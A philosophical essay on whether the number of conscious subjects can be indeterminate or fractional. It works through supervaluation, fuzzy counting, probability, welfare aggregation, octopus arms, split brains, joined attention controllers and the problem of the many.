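In words, there are subjects *x* and *y*, they are different, and every subject is one or the other. Longer formulas of the same form cover three, four and so on. Everything in the formula belongs to pure logic except *S*, which means "is a subject". If *S* is vague, the sentence can be vague too, just as it can be indeterminate whether there are exactly two bald men in a room.

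The phrase "in a room" can also make the count unclear, as when someone is standing in the doorway. Schwitzgebel (2024), in *Conscious Subjects Needn't Be Determinately Countable*, sets such cases aside because his doubts about whole-number counts don't depend on them.

Without *S*, the formula means only that there are exactly two things:

∃*x*∃*y*(*x* ≠ *y* & ∀*z*(*z* = *x* ∨ *z* = *y*))

Sider (2003), in *Against Vague Existence*, argues that a sentence like this cannot be vague. We can explain why a man is borderline bald by saying that he counts as bald on some sharpenings of the word and not on others. To explain vagueness in "there is" the same way, we would have to say that something exists on one sharpening and not on another. But saying that there is such a thing already grants that it exists, so the explanation fails.

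Sider had used this idea in an earlier paper, *Four Dimensionalism* (1997), to argue that it can never be vague whether some particles make up a larger object, because it would then be vague how many objects there are. He accepts there that a count restricted to certain things, such as those in one's "immediate vicinity", can be vague. He also allows that some molecules may definitely make up an object that is a borderline case of a person. The robots in the office could be like that. They are definitely two things, and the only doubt is whether to count them as subjects.

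Sider's argument therefore allows the number of subjects to be indeterminate, provided that subjects are things that would exist whether or not they counted as subjects. This condition is met if we count systems that control their attention with a schema. But if a subject is an extra thing, such as a soul that comes into existence when a controller is good enough, then vagueness about whether the vacuum cleaner has a soul is vagueness about how many things there are. Anyone who thinks subjects are extra things and accepts Sider's argument has to say that a controller's soul definitely exists or definitely doesn't.

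Sider also argues in the 2003 paper that a word has no rival sharpenings if one of its possible meanings fits how people use it and marks a far more natural division in the world than the others do. He thinks "exists" is such a word. If "subject" were another, there would be no borderline subjects to count. But there seems to be no natural division between a controller that corrects 15 percent of its errors about attention and one that corrects 15.1 percent.

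### Three people and two robots

Suppose that a subject must correct some minimum share of its errors about attention, and that our use of the word "subject" is consistent with any minimum from 10 to 20 percent. The people in the office correct far more than that. The delivery robot corrects 16 percent and the vacuum cleaner 13 percent, and the robot also does better in every other respect that might matter.

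If we require 18 percent, neither robot is a subject and the office contains three subjects. If we require 15 percent, the delivery robot is also a subject and there are four. If we require 11 percent, the vacuum cleaner is one too and there are five. On every permissible requirement, if the vacuum cleaner is a subject, so is the delivery robot.

According to supervaluationism, a theory of vagueness, a sentence is definitely true if it is true on every sharpening, definitely false if it is false on every sharpening, and otherwise indeterminate. "There are exactly four subjects in the office" is therefore indeterminate, as are the corresponding sentences for three and five. But it is definitely true that there are at least three subjects and at most five, and that if the vacuum cleaner is a subject, the delivery robot is too.

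The limits of 10 and 20 percent are more exact than any real word would allow. A requirement of 20.5 percent might be neither clearly permissible nor clearly impermissible, so it could be vague which candidates are borderline. This makes no difference in the office, where nothing falls near either limit. But if a third robot corrected 20.3 percent of its errors, it would be unclear whether that robot was a borderline subject or a clear one.

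### One subject, and no telling which

When accuracy counted double, the camera on a swivel scored 7 points and the program that worked through its notes scored 5. When availability counted double, the scores were reversed. Suppose these weightings are the only two ways to sharpen "subject", and that both require at least six points. Then only the camera is a subject under the first weighting, and only the program is under the second.

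"There is exactly one subject" is true on both sharpenings, so the number of subjects is definitely one, even though it is indeterminate whether the camera is a subject and whether the program is. A tree in the dip between two hills may be a similar case. It can be indeterminate which hill it is on, even if every way of drawing the boundary puts it on exactly one.

The result depends on both sharpenings requiring six points. If we could also require only five, both candidates would be subjects on some sharpenings, and if we could require eight, neither would be on some. The count would then be indeterminate between zero, one and two. When each candidate is borderline, the sharpenings of a vague term are unlikely to all give the same count by chance. A more natural way to get a definite count from such candidates would be a rule that allowed each brain only one subject, whichever system had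 the best schema.

People may find it odd that there is definitely one subject when nothing is definitely that subject. Supervaluationists accept this consequence. An epistemicist would say that either the camera or the program is the subject, but that we cannot know which. Sider would reject the consequence. He and David Braun hold that a sentence is neither true nor false while it contains an unsharpened vague expression. If so, "there is exactly one subject" isn't true here, and strictly speaking neither is "there are at least three subjects in the office".

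### A thousand copies

Suppose a laboratory runs a thousand identical copies of a program that corrects 15 percent of its errors about attention. If the threshold for being a subject is 15 percent or lower, all of the copies are subjects, and if it is higher, none are. It is therefore indeterminate whether the count is 0 or 1,000. "There are exactly 500 subjects" is false on every sharpening, so it is definitely false, even though each copy is equally close to being a subject and not being one.

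Schwitzgebel and Nelson describe a similar series. An artificial system in orbit controls 200 robots on a planet's surface, each with its own processor. At first the orbiting system and the robots are all too simple to be conscious, but they improve together in tiny steps. Schwitzgebel and Nelson conclude that at some stages the number of subjects will be indeterminate or intermediate between zero and some larger number. We can be more specific if the robots are identical, each one is a separate candidate, and the orbiting system is better than them in every respect. At any stage, each sharpening then gives 0, 1 or 201 subjects.

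Bostrom (2006), in *Quantity of experience*, argues against the view that a thousand copies in exactly the same state have only one experience among them. On that view, copying a brain in severe pain would add no pain, so there would be no moral objection to copying it on the grounds of added pain. Bostrom finds this implausible. He also thinks the universe is probably infinite, in which case every possible state of a human brain would probably exist somewhere already, and nobody could cause new pain if identical brains shared one experience.

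If Bostrom is wrong, the thousand programs would still be a thousand controllers, so the rule for attention schemas would still give 0 or 1,000 subjects. Schwitzgebel and Nelson's definition counts bundles of experiences, so it would give 0 or 1.

### Degrees of truth

Some logicians treat truth as a matter of degree. We could say that "the delivery robot is a subject" is true to degree 0.6, "the vacuum cleaner is a subject" to degree 0.3, and the same claim about each of the people to degree 1. Mathematicians call a collection with degrees of membership a fuzzy set, and they have proposed several ways to count its members.

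Wygralak (1984), in *A Supplement to Gottwald's Note on Fuzzy Cardinals*, compares a fuzzy set with ordinary sets that have a definite number of members. To find how true it is that the office contains exactly four subjects, we start with the set of the three people and the delivery robot. Including the robot is right to degree 0.6, and leaving out the vacuum cleaner is right to degree 1 − 0.3 = 0.7. A set matches only as well as its worst choice, so this one matches to degree 0.6. The set of the three people and the vacuum cleaner matches to degree 0.3, and any set that leaves out a person matches to degree 0. "Exactly four" is true to the highest of these degrees, 0.6.

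A shorter formula gives the same results. If *a*₁, *a*₂ and so on are the degrees of the candidates from highest to lowest, with *a*₀ = 1 and a degree of 0 once the candidates run out, "exactly *k*" is true to degree min(*a*ₖ, 1 − *a*ₖ₊₁). For the office:

- exactly three: min(1, 1 − 0.6) = 0.4
- exactly four: min(0.6, 1 − 0.3) = 0.6
- exactly five: min(0.3, 1 − 0) = 0.3

These degrees add up to 1.3, so they are not probabilities. Wygralak shows that at most one number can have a degree above a half. Here, that number is four.

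He prefers this method partly because it treats subjects and non-subjects alike. If there are five candidates, "exactly four are subjects" should be as true as "exactly one is not", and his formula gives both a degree of 0.6. An earlier method lacks this property because it counts only the definite cases and treats that count as completely true. It would be completely true that exactly three of the five candidates in the office are subjects, and also that none of the five is a non-subject, since none is definitely a non-subject.

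Wygralak's method works less well for the thousand copies. If "this copy is a subject" is true to degree 0.5 for each copy, the formula gives min(0.5, 0.5) = 0.5 for "exactly 500", and also 0.5 for every other whole number from 0 to 1,000. The copies are alike in every way, so a count of 500 should be impossible, but the formula uses only their degrees and can't take into account that either all of them are subjects or none are. The same problem arises with the camera and the program, where "exactly one" is only half true if both have a degree of 0.5.

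### Fractions of a subject

A simpler method is to add up the degrees, which for the office gives 1 + 1 + 1 + 0.6 + 0.3 = 3.9. *A bag theoretic fuzzy count and cardinality of fuzzy sets* (Jena and Ghosh, 2013) credits this method to De Luca and Termini, and the idea of expressing the count as a fuzzy number instead of a single sum to Zadeh. Wygralak also thinks that a degree for each whole number is more suitable. One drawback of the sum is that it doesn't distinguish a few clear subjects from many borderline ones. A warehouse with 39 machines, each a subject to degree 0.1, would also get 3.9, although it contains no clear subjects and the office contains three.

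Someone could take 3.9 literally, as three whole subjects and nine-tenths of another. Bostrom makes the best-developed case for such fractions. He imagines a computer built from unreliable parts, running a program that would produce an experience on an ordinary machine. Each part has a built-in chance, say 99 percent, of giving the right output, and on one run every part happens to do so. We can then imagine a series of machines with less and less reliable parts that still all happen to give the right outputs, ending with a machine whose parts give outputs that have nothing to do with their inputs. This last machine goes through the right steps by accident, so it isn't running the program.

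Bostrom suggests that as the machines become less reliable, the quantity of experience falls while its quality stays the same, so one machine in the series might produce, for example, 0.85 of a mind. He thinks it would be arbitrary for the experience to disappear at some exact level of reliability. He also doesn't think it grows fainter or loses parts, because every machine goes through the same steps.

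Bostrom acknowledges that we could instead call it indeterminate whether such a machine is running the program. He says we could still adopt fractions even then to refine our concept of a mind, because they would let us express definite facts that the original concept is too coarse to express. This makes fractions easier to accept but also weakens them. If 0.85 of a mind is such a refinement, it measures how reliable the machine's parts are on a scale we chose.

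It is also doubtful whether the argument applies to the robots. Bostrom kept the steps the same to vary only the quantity of experience. A robot that corrects 13 percent of its errors goes through different steps from one that corrects 16 percent, so any experiences they had would probably differ in quality. Bostrom makes a similar point about infants, animals and people falling asleep, where the quality of experience changes but the quantity may not.

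Schwitzgebel and Nelson consider several ways to represent a count between zero and one. A single number would suit some intermediate cases. Suppose a global workspace of size 1,000 made exactly zero subjects, one of size 2,000 made exactly one, and everything between them was definitely intermediate. A workspace of size 1,500 would then be 0.5 of a subject if the number rose linearly with size, but about 0.58 if it rose with the logarithm of size. They leave open which relation would be right. They also note that a number such as 0.9 could instead show that an indeterminate case is close to being definitely one subject.

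Single numbers may suggest more precision than there is. Less committal alternatives are the interval (0, 1), which means only that the count is somewhere between zero and one, and the set {0, 1}, which means that the count is indeterminate between the two. The difference matters more for the thousand copies, because the interval from 0 to 1,000 includes 500 and the set {0, 1,000} does not. If a system can fall short in several independent respects, Schwitzgebel and Nelson suggest using a list of numbers (a vector) or a region in a multidimensional space. With accuracy first and availability second, the camera could be (3, 1) and the program (1, 3), with no need to decide which is nearer to being a subject.

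Schwitzgebel and Nelson find that philosophers they talk to are more sceptical about fractional subjects than about indeterminate ones, and they think the sceptics may be right. It isn't obvious what would make a system exactly 0.8 of a subject rather than some other fraction. But they say they have never seen a well-developed argument against fractional subjects from someone who takes consciousness to be part of nature. Their thesis requires only that the number of subjects can be indeterminate or not a whole number.

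### When the count is merely unknown

Suppose instead that both robots are sealed and that each left the factory with either an excellent attention schema or none. From the factory's records, we estimate a probability of 0.6 that the delivery robot has one and 0.3 that the vacuum cleaner does, and learning about one robot would not change our estimate for the other. The office contains three subjects if neither robot has a schema, which has probability 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.28. It contains five if both do, with probability 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18, and four if only one does, with probability 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.54.

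The figure of 0.54 treats the robots as independent, which may be a mistake. Suppose an epistemicist is right and there is a single true requirement, equally likely to be anywhere from 10 to 20 percent. The delivery robot, which corrects 16 percent of its errors, still has a 0.6 probability of being a subject, and the vacuum cleaner still has 0.3. But there are exactly four subjects only if the requirement is between 13 and 16 percent, and the probability of that is 0.3, not 0.54. Part of the 0.54 came from the possibility that the vacuum cleaner is a subject and the delivery robot is not, which a shared requirement rules out.

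| Treatment | Exactly 3 | Exactly 4 | Exactly 5 | A thousand copies, each at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharpenings | True on some | True on some | True on some | 0 or 1,000 |
| Degrees of truth | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.3 | Every number from 0 to 1,000 is half true |
| Adding fractions | – | 3.9 in total | – | 500 |
| Probability, independent candidates | 0.28 | 0.54 | 0.18 | Almost certainly between 450 and 550 |
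| Probability, one unknown requirement | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 or 1,000, equally likely |

Every row except the one for sharpenings can start from the same 0.6 and 0.3, but the numbers mean different things in different rows. If 0.6 is the probability that a sealed robot has a schema, opening the robot will change it to 0 or 1. If it is a degree of truth, we could know everything about the robot and it would still be 0.6. If it is a fraction of a subject, it is a definite amount, and two such robots would make 1.2 subjects. If it is the share of the permissible requirements that the robot meets, it depends on where we think the permissible range ends. With a range from 10 to 22 percent, the same robot would get 0.5.

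A total can also be ambiguous. Weighting each possible count by its probability gives an average of 3.9 whether or not the candidates are independent, since 3 × 0.28 + 4 × 0.54 + 5 × 0.18 and 3 × 0.4 + 4 × 0.3 + 5 × 0.3 both equal 3.9. On this reading, one of the whole numbers being averaged is the correct count. If 3.9 is instead a sum of fractions, it is supposed to be the correct count itself.

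### Adding up welfare

These differences affect moral decisions. Many people think we should reduce total suffering, and the total depends on who counts as a subject. Suppose each of the thousand copies would undergo 10 units of suffering if it were a subject. The total is then 10,000 units on some sharpenings and zero on the rest.

One approach is to give each copy half the weight of a clear subject, for a total of 5,000 units. Tomasik (2015), in *Fuzzy, Nested Minds Problematize Utilitarian Aggregation*, describes a similar procedure, in which we pick out individuals, weight each by how sentient it appears, and add up the results. He also considers creating a template for each kind of experience and weighting systems by how well they match it. He finds none of his proposals especially promising, because the totals depend on where we draw boundaries between minds and on whether we also count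 the smaller systems inside larger ones. For now, he continues to use the first procedure, which he calls "hacky".

The thousand copies raise a separate problem, since their boundaries are clear. Giving each copy half weight makes them equivalent to 500 clear subjects who suffer 10 units each, for a total of 5,000. That would be correct if the copies were half-subjects in Bostrom's sense. He says that when the quantity of a pain falls from 1 to 0.3, there is less pain in exactly the same sense as when one subject has it instead of two. But if each copy is merely a borderline subject, no sharpening gives a total of 5,000.

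Tomasik bases his weights on a different idea, that every system is conscious to some degree. The Global Priorities Institute's *Mind and Value Research Agenda* lists the related open question of whether pains of the same intensity could differ in how conscious they are. If they could, a less conscious pain might deserve less weight. That would be a reason to discount the pain of a definite subject who was only slightly conscious, but it wouldn't tell us how to treat a program that was a borderline subject.

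We could also calculate the total on each sharpening and take the average. If we treat all the requirements from 10 to 20 percent equally, half of them include the copies, and the average is again 5,000 units. Suppose the laboratory could switch the programs off, but doing so would interrupt a hospital's equipment and cause its patients 5,500 units of suffering. By this average, we should leave the programs on. But the meaning of "subject" doesn't determine how to space the requirements, and we could just as well space them by ratio, so that going from 10 to 12 percent counts as much as going from 15 to 18. About 58.5 percent of the range would then include the copies, the average would be 5,850 units, and we should switch the programs off.

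An average is easier to justify when the count is unknown than when it is indeterminate. If the laboratory had a thousand independent sealed programs, each with an even chance of being a subject, the true total would almost certainly be between 4,500 and 5,500 units, and 5,000 would be a good estimate. When the total is indeterminate, there is no true figure to estimate. One could still defend averaging as a fair compromise between the sharpenings, but that would require a moral argument.

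The remaining option is to report every total that the sharpenings allow. For the thousand copies, these totals are 0 and 10,000. Calling this a range from 0 to 10,000 would be misleading, because no figure in between is possible. There can be more than one possible total even when the number of subjects is definite. There is definitely one subject among the camera and the program, but it is indeterminate which. If the camera would suffer 10 units and the program 4, the total is indeterminate between 10 and 4.

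Reporting all the totals doesn't settle whether the laboratory should switch the programs off. On some sharpenings, switching them off would prevent 10,000 units of suffering and cause 5,500, while on others it would cause 5,500 and prevent none. Some choices are easier. Suppose the laboratory could redesign the programs, with no downside, so that each would suffer only 4 units if it were a subject. The total would then be lower on some sharpenings and higher on none, so the laboratory would have a good reason to redesign them without first deciding how many subjects it was running.

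## Cases between one subject and several

In the office and laboratory cases, the candidates were clear, and the only doubt was whether to count them as subjects. The number of subjects can also be indeterminate when an attention schema of the right kind is clearly present, because it may be unclear whether there is one schema or two, or whether two schemas serve one controller or two.

Suppose engineers join two attention controllers with a few cables. If Sider is right that it is never vague what exists, then at least three things definitely exist, namely each controller and the pair. It may still be vague whether "a system that controls its attention with a schema" applies to each controller or only to the pair. The number of subjects would then be indeterminate between one and two, even if both schemas were excellent.

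### What would make two schemas one

Two schemas might count as one if they share their content, if a single controller uses them both, or if they model the same attention. Schemas share content only if a change in one carries over to the other. Two of the laboratory's thousand programs hold identical records, but they don't share content, because altering one program's record has no effect on the other's.

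These standards can give different answers, even for the eight-position spotlight. Suppose one spotlight has two motors, each with its own controller and register. The registers usually match because both track the same light, but neither affects the other. Or suppose one controller runs two spotlights in different rooms and keeps a separate register for each. Finally, suppose two controllers each run their own spotlight, and a cable copies every change in either register to the other, so the lights move together.

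| Arrangement | Shared content | Shared controller | Same attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two controllers, one spotlight | No | No | Yes |
| One controller, two spotlights | No | Yes | No |
| Two controllers, two spotlights, linked registers | Yes | No | No |

A different arrangement counts as a single schema under each of the three standards. If an ordinary adult's schema met all three, the human case would give us no reason to prefer one, and what "one schema" means for other systems might be indeterminate.

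The rule for attention schemas counts control systems, so sharing a controller seems to matter most. But two controllers can share any amount of their work, and the sharing of content also comes in degrees. If the cable is faulty, the registers might share only 1.5 of a possible 3 bits. That figure is definite, but we can't determine from it whether to count one schema or two.

### A poor schema and a rich one in the same brain

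The monkey that Graziano and Webb describe, with one schema in its midbrain and a richer one in its cortex, may be a natural example. The two schemas would overlap in content, since both would track where the eyes are turning, and they would model some of the same attention. Graziano and Webb describe the cortex's control as layered over the midbrain's, which could mean two controllers or one controller with two levels.

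The number of subjects depends on this and on whether any attention schema is enough (the schema cut-off) or the schema must have the right content (the content cut-off).

| | Two control systems | One control system | Indeterminate whether one or two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schema cut-off | 2 subjects | 1 subject | Indeterminate between 1 and 2 |
| Content cut-off | 1 subject | 1 subject | 1 subject |

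The content cut-off gives one subject in every column because the midbrain's schema contains too little to make anything a subject by itself. A monkey can therefore definitely be one subject even when it is indeterminate how many control systems it has. But if nothing decides between the cut-offs, the number of subjects is indeterminate even when the two systems are clearly separate. The content cut-off's answer is also less secure if the midbrain's schema is richer than Graziano and Webb suppose, as it might be if the midbrain helps to control covert attention.

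Under the schema cut-off, a frog with a schema in its optic tectum is a subject. This makes the cut-off harder to apply to the monkey, which has a similar schema in the corresponding part of its brain. Fischer, Shriver and St. Jules, in *Do Brains Contain Many Conscious Subsystems?*, give an argument that would make this part of the monkey's brain a subject too. They start from the premises that some parts of a brain would be conscious if they operated alone, and that anything that would be conscious alone is also conscious as part of a larger conscious system. Many researchers reject the second premise and adopt principles on which one conscious system cannot contain another.

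Fischer and colleagues think both premises are improbable. They doubt that many groups of neurons have the relations to the senses, other mental states and behaviour that make a state conscious on standard functionalist views. This is a good reply for an arbitrary clump of neurons, but a weaker one for the midbrain, which receives signals from several senses and moves the eyes.

They also calculate what would follow if there were about one conscious system for every 220 million neurons. A chicken has about that many neurons and a human about 86 billion, so a human brain would contain roughly 400 times as many subjects as a chicken's. Counting attention schemas could give a very different ratio. A chicken and a human each have a midbrain controller and may each have a forebrain controller, so each might contain two subjects.

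### Finding several subjects in one animal

Gottlieb and Fischer compare two strategies for showing that an animal contains more than one subject. One of them, the duplication strategy, suits split-brain patients, whose hemispheres have been surgically disconnected. Patients who have lost the use of an entire hemisphere are clearly conscious. Each hemisphere of a split brain, together with the rest of the body, is physically like one of these patients, so each should be enough for consciousness.

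That does not establish that there are two subjects, because the hemispheres might work together so closely that they produce only one. The strategy therefore also requires checking whether the patient can use information from both hemispheres together. Split-brain patients can say what they see on the right and draw what they see on the left, but not the other way round. If experiences belong to the same subject only when their contents are jointly available for speech, reasoning and action, the patient contains two subjects. The philosopher Elizabeth Schechter defends this conclusion. Tim Bayne and David Chalmers offer another interpretation, in which the patient has the experiences together but can't use their contents together.

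The mind-first strategy starts by separating an animal's minds without asking whether they are conscious. We could count a part as a separate mind if it could do its work alone. Schechter instead asks whether mental states affect each other directly. Your belief that there is beer in the fridge can cause you to see the beer, but only because you walk over and open the door. States in different minds affect each other only in such indirect ways. After separating the minds, we would use a theory or behavioural sign of consciousness to decide which are conscious.

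The rule for attention schemas is a mind-first strategy, since it first separates control systems and then classifies the schema each one has. Gottlieb and Fischer warn that such strategies depend on disputed assumptions about what a mind is and what makes one conscious. The duplication strategy avoids many of these assumptions, but it needs a creature that is known to be conscious and closely matches the part in question, and no such creature exists for an octopus arm.

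### The octopus

About 350 million of an octopus's 500 million neurons are in its arms. Its central brain seems to have no point-by-point map of its body, which lacks joints that could serve as landmarks. The brain sends a general command, and the arm's nerves control the details of the movement using the arm's own sensors. To fetch something, for example, the arm bends like an elbow at a suitable point, following a pattern stored in its nerves.

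Carls-Diamante (2022), in *Where Is It Like to Be an Octopus?*, notes that severed arms behave almost exactly as they do on an intact animal. In an experiment Rowell published in 1963, an amputated arm flinched and moved away from a pinprick. According to Harvard's *Thinking like an octopus* (2010), the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith thinks there is some evidence that the arms have something like minds of their own, though he calls the question controversial.

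Carls-Diamante (2017) argues in *The octopus and the unity of consciousness* that an octopus's consciousness, if it has any, may not be unified. Her 2022 article explores the possibility that each arm has its own field of consciousness. Counting the brain, that could make nine subjects. Nerves also link the arms to one another, so there might instead be two subjects, one for the brain and one for all the arms together. Godfrey-Smith has suggested that an octopus might switch between being one subject, when the brain takes control, and two, when it doesn't. But Gottlieb and Fischer report that he considers both nine subjects and two unlikely.

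They object that the behaviour of severed arms is a poor guide to intact animals. Cutting off an arm could create a new subject, much as an amoeba becomes two when it divides. In an intact octopus, the brain and arms seem to interact directly. Gutnick and colleagues found in 2011 that an octopus can guide one arm through a maze using visual information, which only its brain receives. Crook argued in 2021 that when acid enters an arm, the brain, not the arm, processes the injury signals. *Cephalopod Behavior* describes brain lobes that combine signals from throughout the body, much as a mammal's cortex does.

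*The Case for Octopus Consciousness* lists other obstacles to unity, including differences between the two sides of the brain and competition between the senses. But most animals share these obstacles, so they give little reason to count more subjects in an octopus than in other animals.

By the rule for attention schemas, acting independently is not enough to make an arm a subject. Signals from some of an arm's suckers may suppress signals from others, but such suppression also happens in a horseshoe crab's eye without any model. The stored pattern for bending the arm describes a movement, so at most it belongs to a body schema. Gottlieb and Fischer find no evidence that an arm is aware of its own sensory and motor states, and nobody seems to have tested whether an arm models its attention.

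Researchers could adapt the error test for a frog's tectum to an octopus by shifting an attached arm's attention from one sucker to another. If no arm has an attention schema, the octopus contains at most one subject, unless its brain contains several control systems. If every arm has one, the number of subjects could be nine, one or indeterminate, depending on how closely the arms and brain share control. The number is currently unknown, which does not show that it is indeterminate.

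### Joining two brains one connection at a time

The philosopher Luke Roelofs describes a case in which more research might not settle how many subjects there are. Two separate conscious brains are joined by one neural connection at a time until they form a single subject. Schwitzgebel and Nelson apply the same four options here as for the row of machines: the number of subjects might never change, always be zero, jump suddenly or change without a sharp boundary.

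Roelofs holds that every combination of things is a conscious subject, so the number of subjects stays the same, but thinks there is no exact moment at which two *intelligent* subjects become one. Integrated information theory, which connects consciousness with how a system combines information, implies that the number changes suddenly, since its mathematics always produces a whole number of subjects. Schwitzgebel objects that on this theory a tiny structural difference can change the number enormously.

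Schwitzgebel and Nelson (2023) argue in *Introspection in Group Minds, Disunities of Consciousness, and Indiscrete Persons* that sudden changes in the brains themselves, like water freezing, would rule out indeterminate numbers of subjects only if they occurred in every possible way of joining minds. Each change would also have to come exactly where two subjects became one.

A pair of attention controllers need not contain a definite number of subjects. Suppose both steer the same spotlight of attention, and one estimates that it points at 10 degrees while the other estimates 20. Each controller works from a weighted average, giving weight *w* to the other's estimate and 1 − *w* to its own. When *w* is 0, they work from 10 and 20 degrees. When *w* is 0.25, they work from 12.5 and 17.5, and when it is 0.5, both work from 15.

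The gap between them is 10(1 − 2*w*) degrees, so it disappears at exactly *w* = 0.5. At 0.49 the gap is only 0.2 degrees, and the controllers would already steer almost identically. The exact threshold therefore gives us no better reason to say that two systems become one at 0.5 than the threshold of stability gave us for saying where subjects begin.

### The orbiting computer and its robots

Schwitzgebel and Nelson based their orbiting system and its 200 robots on Ann Leckie's novel *Ancillary Justice*. In the full version, a computer called Aleph stays in constant contact with ten platoons of twenty robots on the planet below. If Aleph does all the thinking and the robots only send pictures and sound, there is presumably one mind. If the robots do all the thinking and Aleph only relays messages, there are 200. If Aleph and the robots all think for themselves and exchange brief messages,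 there are 201. But fast, rich connections between their centres of thought could make them a single mind.

The difficult cases are between one subject and several. Suppose sixteen robots in a platoon judge that half the flowers in a field are blue, while the other four judge that 70 percent are. Aleph might adopt the majority's figure or take a weighted average, 50 × 16/20 + 70 × 4/20 = 54 percent, and send the result back. Each robot might then keep its own estimate, accept Aleph's or settle on something in between. Robots follow whichever plan is stronger, so if one robot's plan to pick a certain flower has a strength of 3.4 and Aleph's plan for it to pick another has a strength of 2.6, the robot follows its own. It is hard to say whether this is one mind making a decision or two minds negotiating.

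Schwitzgebel and Nelson discuss minds in general, not attention schemas. To apply the rule to their case, suppose that Aleph and every robot have good attention schemas, and that each robot steers its attention partly by its own schema and partly by Aleph's. Suppose also that a robot belongs to Aleph's control system if it relies on Aleph's schema for at least a certain share of its steering, and that any minimum from 40 to 60 percent is a permissible sharpening. The possible numbers of subjects then depend on how reliance on Aleph's schema varies among the robots.

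| Each robot's reliance on Aleph's schema | Possible numbers of subjects |
|---|---|
| 50% for all 200 robots | 1 or 201 |
| 90% for 100 robots and 10% for the other 100 | 101 |
| 41% in the first platoon, 43% in the next, and so on up to 59% | 1, 21, 41, and so on up to 201 |

Schwitzgebel and Nelson warn that saying a system somewhere between 1 and 201 subjects has 101 would make it seem too much like a group of 101 ordinary people. In the table, 101 is the correct count when half the robots are firmly attached to Aleph and half are almost independent, but no sharpening gives 101 when every robot is half attached.

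The table leaves out some possibilities. Schwitzgebel and Nelson note that there might be ten minds, one for each platoon, or 202, if the whole system has a mind in addition to Aleph's and the robots'. The robots' links to each other could matter as well as their links to Aleph.

In such a system, it may even be unclear whose attention a schema represents. When Aleph tracks a robot's attention, it is modelling its own attention if the two form one system, and another's if they don't. If it is indeterminate whether they form one system, it is also indeterminate whether Aleph is modelling itself or another. Schwitzgebel and Nelson make a similar point about introspection, which might have no sharp boundary with communication. They also consider a robot who throws herself into a volcano on Aleph's instructions. She may be a person dying at someone else's command, or something more like a limb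 that a larger person has chosen to sacrifice.

### When subjects overlap

Most philosophers have assumed that unity of experience is transitive. If you experience *A* together with *B*, and *B* together with *C*, then you must experience *A* together with *C*. Not all relations work this way. If Ann lives next door to Ben and Ben lives next door to Carla, Ann need not live next door to Carla. Schwitzgebel and Nelson consider what would follow if unity were not transitive either.

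Schwitzgebel and Nelson imagine two aliens whose brains share a tiny piece of tissue. Each alien has a million experiences of its own, and they share one, the faint sound of a distant motor. Schwitzgebel and Nelson call this case Tiny Overlap and consider it plausible that there are two subjects. In Massive Overlap, a million experiences are shared and only two are not, one of a green dot on the left and one of a red dot on the right. Each of these two experiences is unified with every experience except the other. This seems to be one slightly disunified subject. If the aliens' brains gradually fuse, turning Tiny Overlap into Massive Overlap, the number of subjects seems indeterminate at some stages.

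But Schwitzgebel and Nelson's own definition of a subject, as a maximal bundle of unified experiences, does not distinguish the two cases. In Tiny Overlap, each bundle contains one alien's million private experiences and the shared one. In Massive Overlap, each bundle contains the million shared experiences and one of the dots. Both cases therefore have two maximal bundles of 1,000,001 experiences, which makes two subjects. If we instead count everything linked by a chain of unified experiences as one subject, both cases have one. To get two subjects in Tiny Overlap and one in Massive Overlap, we have to consider how much the bundles share, which is a matter of degree.

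Barry Dainton and Tim Bayne object that we can't imagine what it would be like to have such partly unified experiences. Schwitzgebel and Nelson reply, as they do about half-conscious states, that this would require us to combine *A*, *B* and *C* in a single act of imagination while leaving *A* and *C* apart. A creature whose imagination was spread over partly connected tentacles might manage it. This reply weakens the objection but doesn't establish that unity can fail to be transitive. Even if unity must be transitive, the number of subjects might still be indeterminate, because it could be indeterminate whether two experiences were unified at all.

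Control systems can overlap in this way. For example, two robots could share a box that holds record *B*. One robot steers its attention using *B* and its own record *A*, and the other uses *B* and its own record *C*. Both controllers use *B*, but neither uses *A* and *C* together. If Dainton and Bayne are right that experiences cannot overlap like this, the boundaries between subjects will not always match the boundaries between controllers, and counting control systems may give the wrong number of subjects.

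Insisting on a definite number also creates problems. In another of Schwitzgebel and Nelson's cases, 200 robots share 999,999 experiences that arise in one box, and each also has a single experience of its own, such as a barely noticeable shape at the edge of its vision. If a prankster switches off the private experiences, either the number of minds falls from 200 to one with almost no change in what anyone experiences, or there are still 200 minds with nothing in their experience to distinguish them.

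### The problem of the many

A different puzzle arises even for one person sitting alone. A cloud has no sharp edge, so many slightly different collections of droplets are equally good candidates for being the cloud. Peter Unger introduced this problem of the many in 1980 and applied it to conscious beings in 2004. Segal's *Materialism and Mental Manyism* sets out the argument. If you are a material thing, some collection of particles makes you up. Millions of other collections differ from it by only a few particles, and each makes up something almost exactly like you. If you are conscious, so are they, and there are millions of conscious beings in your chair.

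Cutter, in *The Many-Subjects Argument against Physicalism*, gives a version about parts. A brain kept alive in a vat, just like yours but missing one neuron, would presumably be conscious. All of your brain except that neuron is exactly like the brain in the vat, so that part of your brain should be conscious too. The same argument applies to every other neuron, so many overlapping parts of your brain should be conscious. Cutter concludes that we have reason to reject physicalism in favour of dualism, since a law of nature could connect all these overlapping objects with a single conscious being.

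Your brain and your brain minus one neuron never attend to different things, whereas the two controllers in a half-joined brain can send attention to different places, at least while the links between them are weak. Giving every brain a perfectly sharp edge would remove one source of these extra candidates, but it would leave it just as unclear when two joined brains become one subject.

One reply to the problem of the many is that every sharpening of "cloud" picks out exactly one collection of droplets, so there is definitely one cloud, as with the camera and the program. Segal doubts that this reply works for subjects, because being conscious does not seem to be vague. Cutter adds that if it did work, then whenever you were in severe pain, it would be indeterminate for each candidate subject whether it felt severe pain or nothing at all. He finds this far harder to accept than a snail that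 is a borderline case of consciousness.

Sider has suggested instead that "conscious" works like "house". All of a house except one window is not a second house, and on his view a large part of a conscious thing is not itself conscious. Cutter calls this a "wretched subterfuge". He argues that if a part of you is physically just like something in agony, belonging to something larger does not make it any better off.

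The rule of counting control systems needs a further provision, that candidates which almost completely overlap count only once. Your brain and your brain minus one neuron contain the same attention schema by all three standards, since the content, the controller and the attention are the same. But the question of exactly which neurons make up the control system has many slightly different answers. Counting processes instead of objects does not solve the problem either. Cutter points out that if a pain is a complex event in the brain, the same event minus the movement of one particle would seem to be a pain as well.

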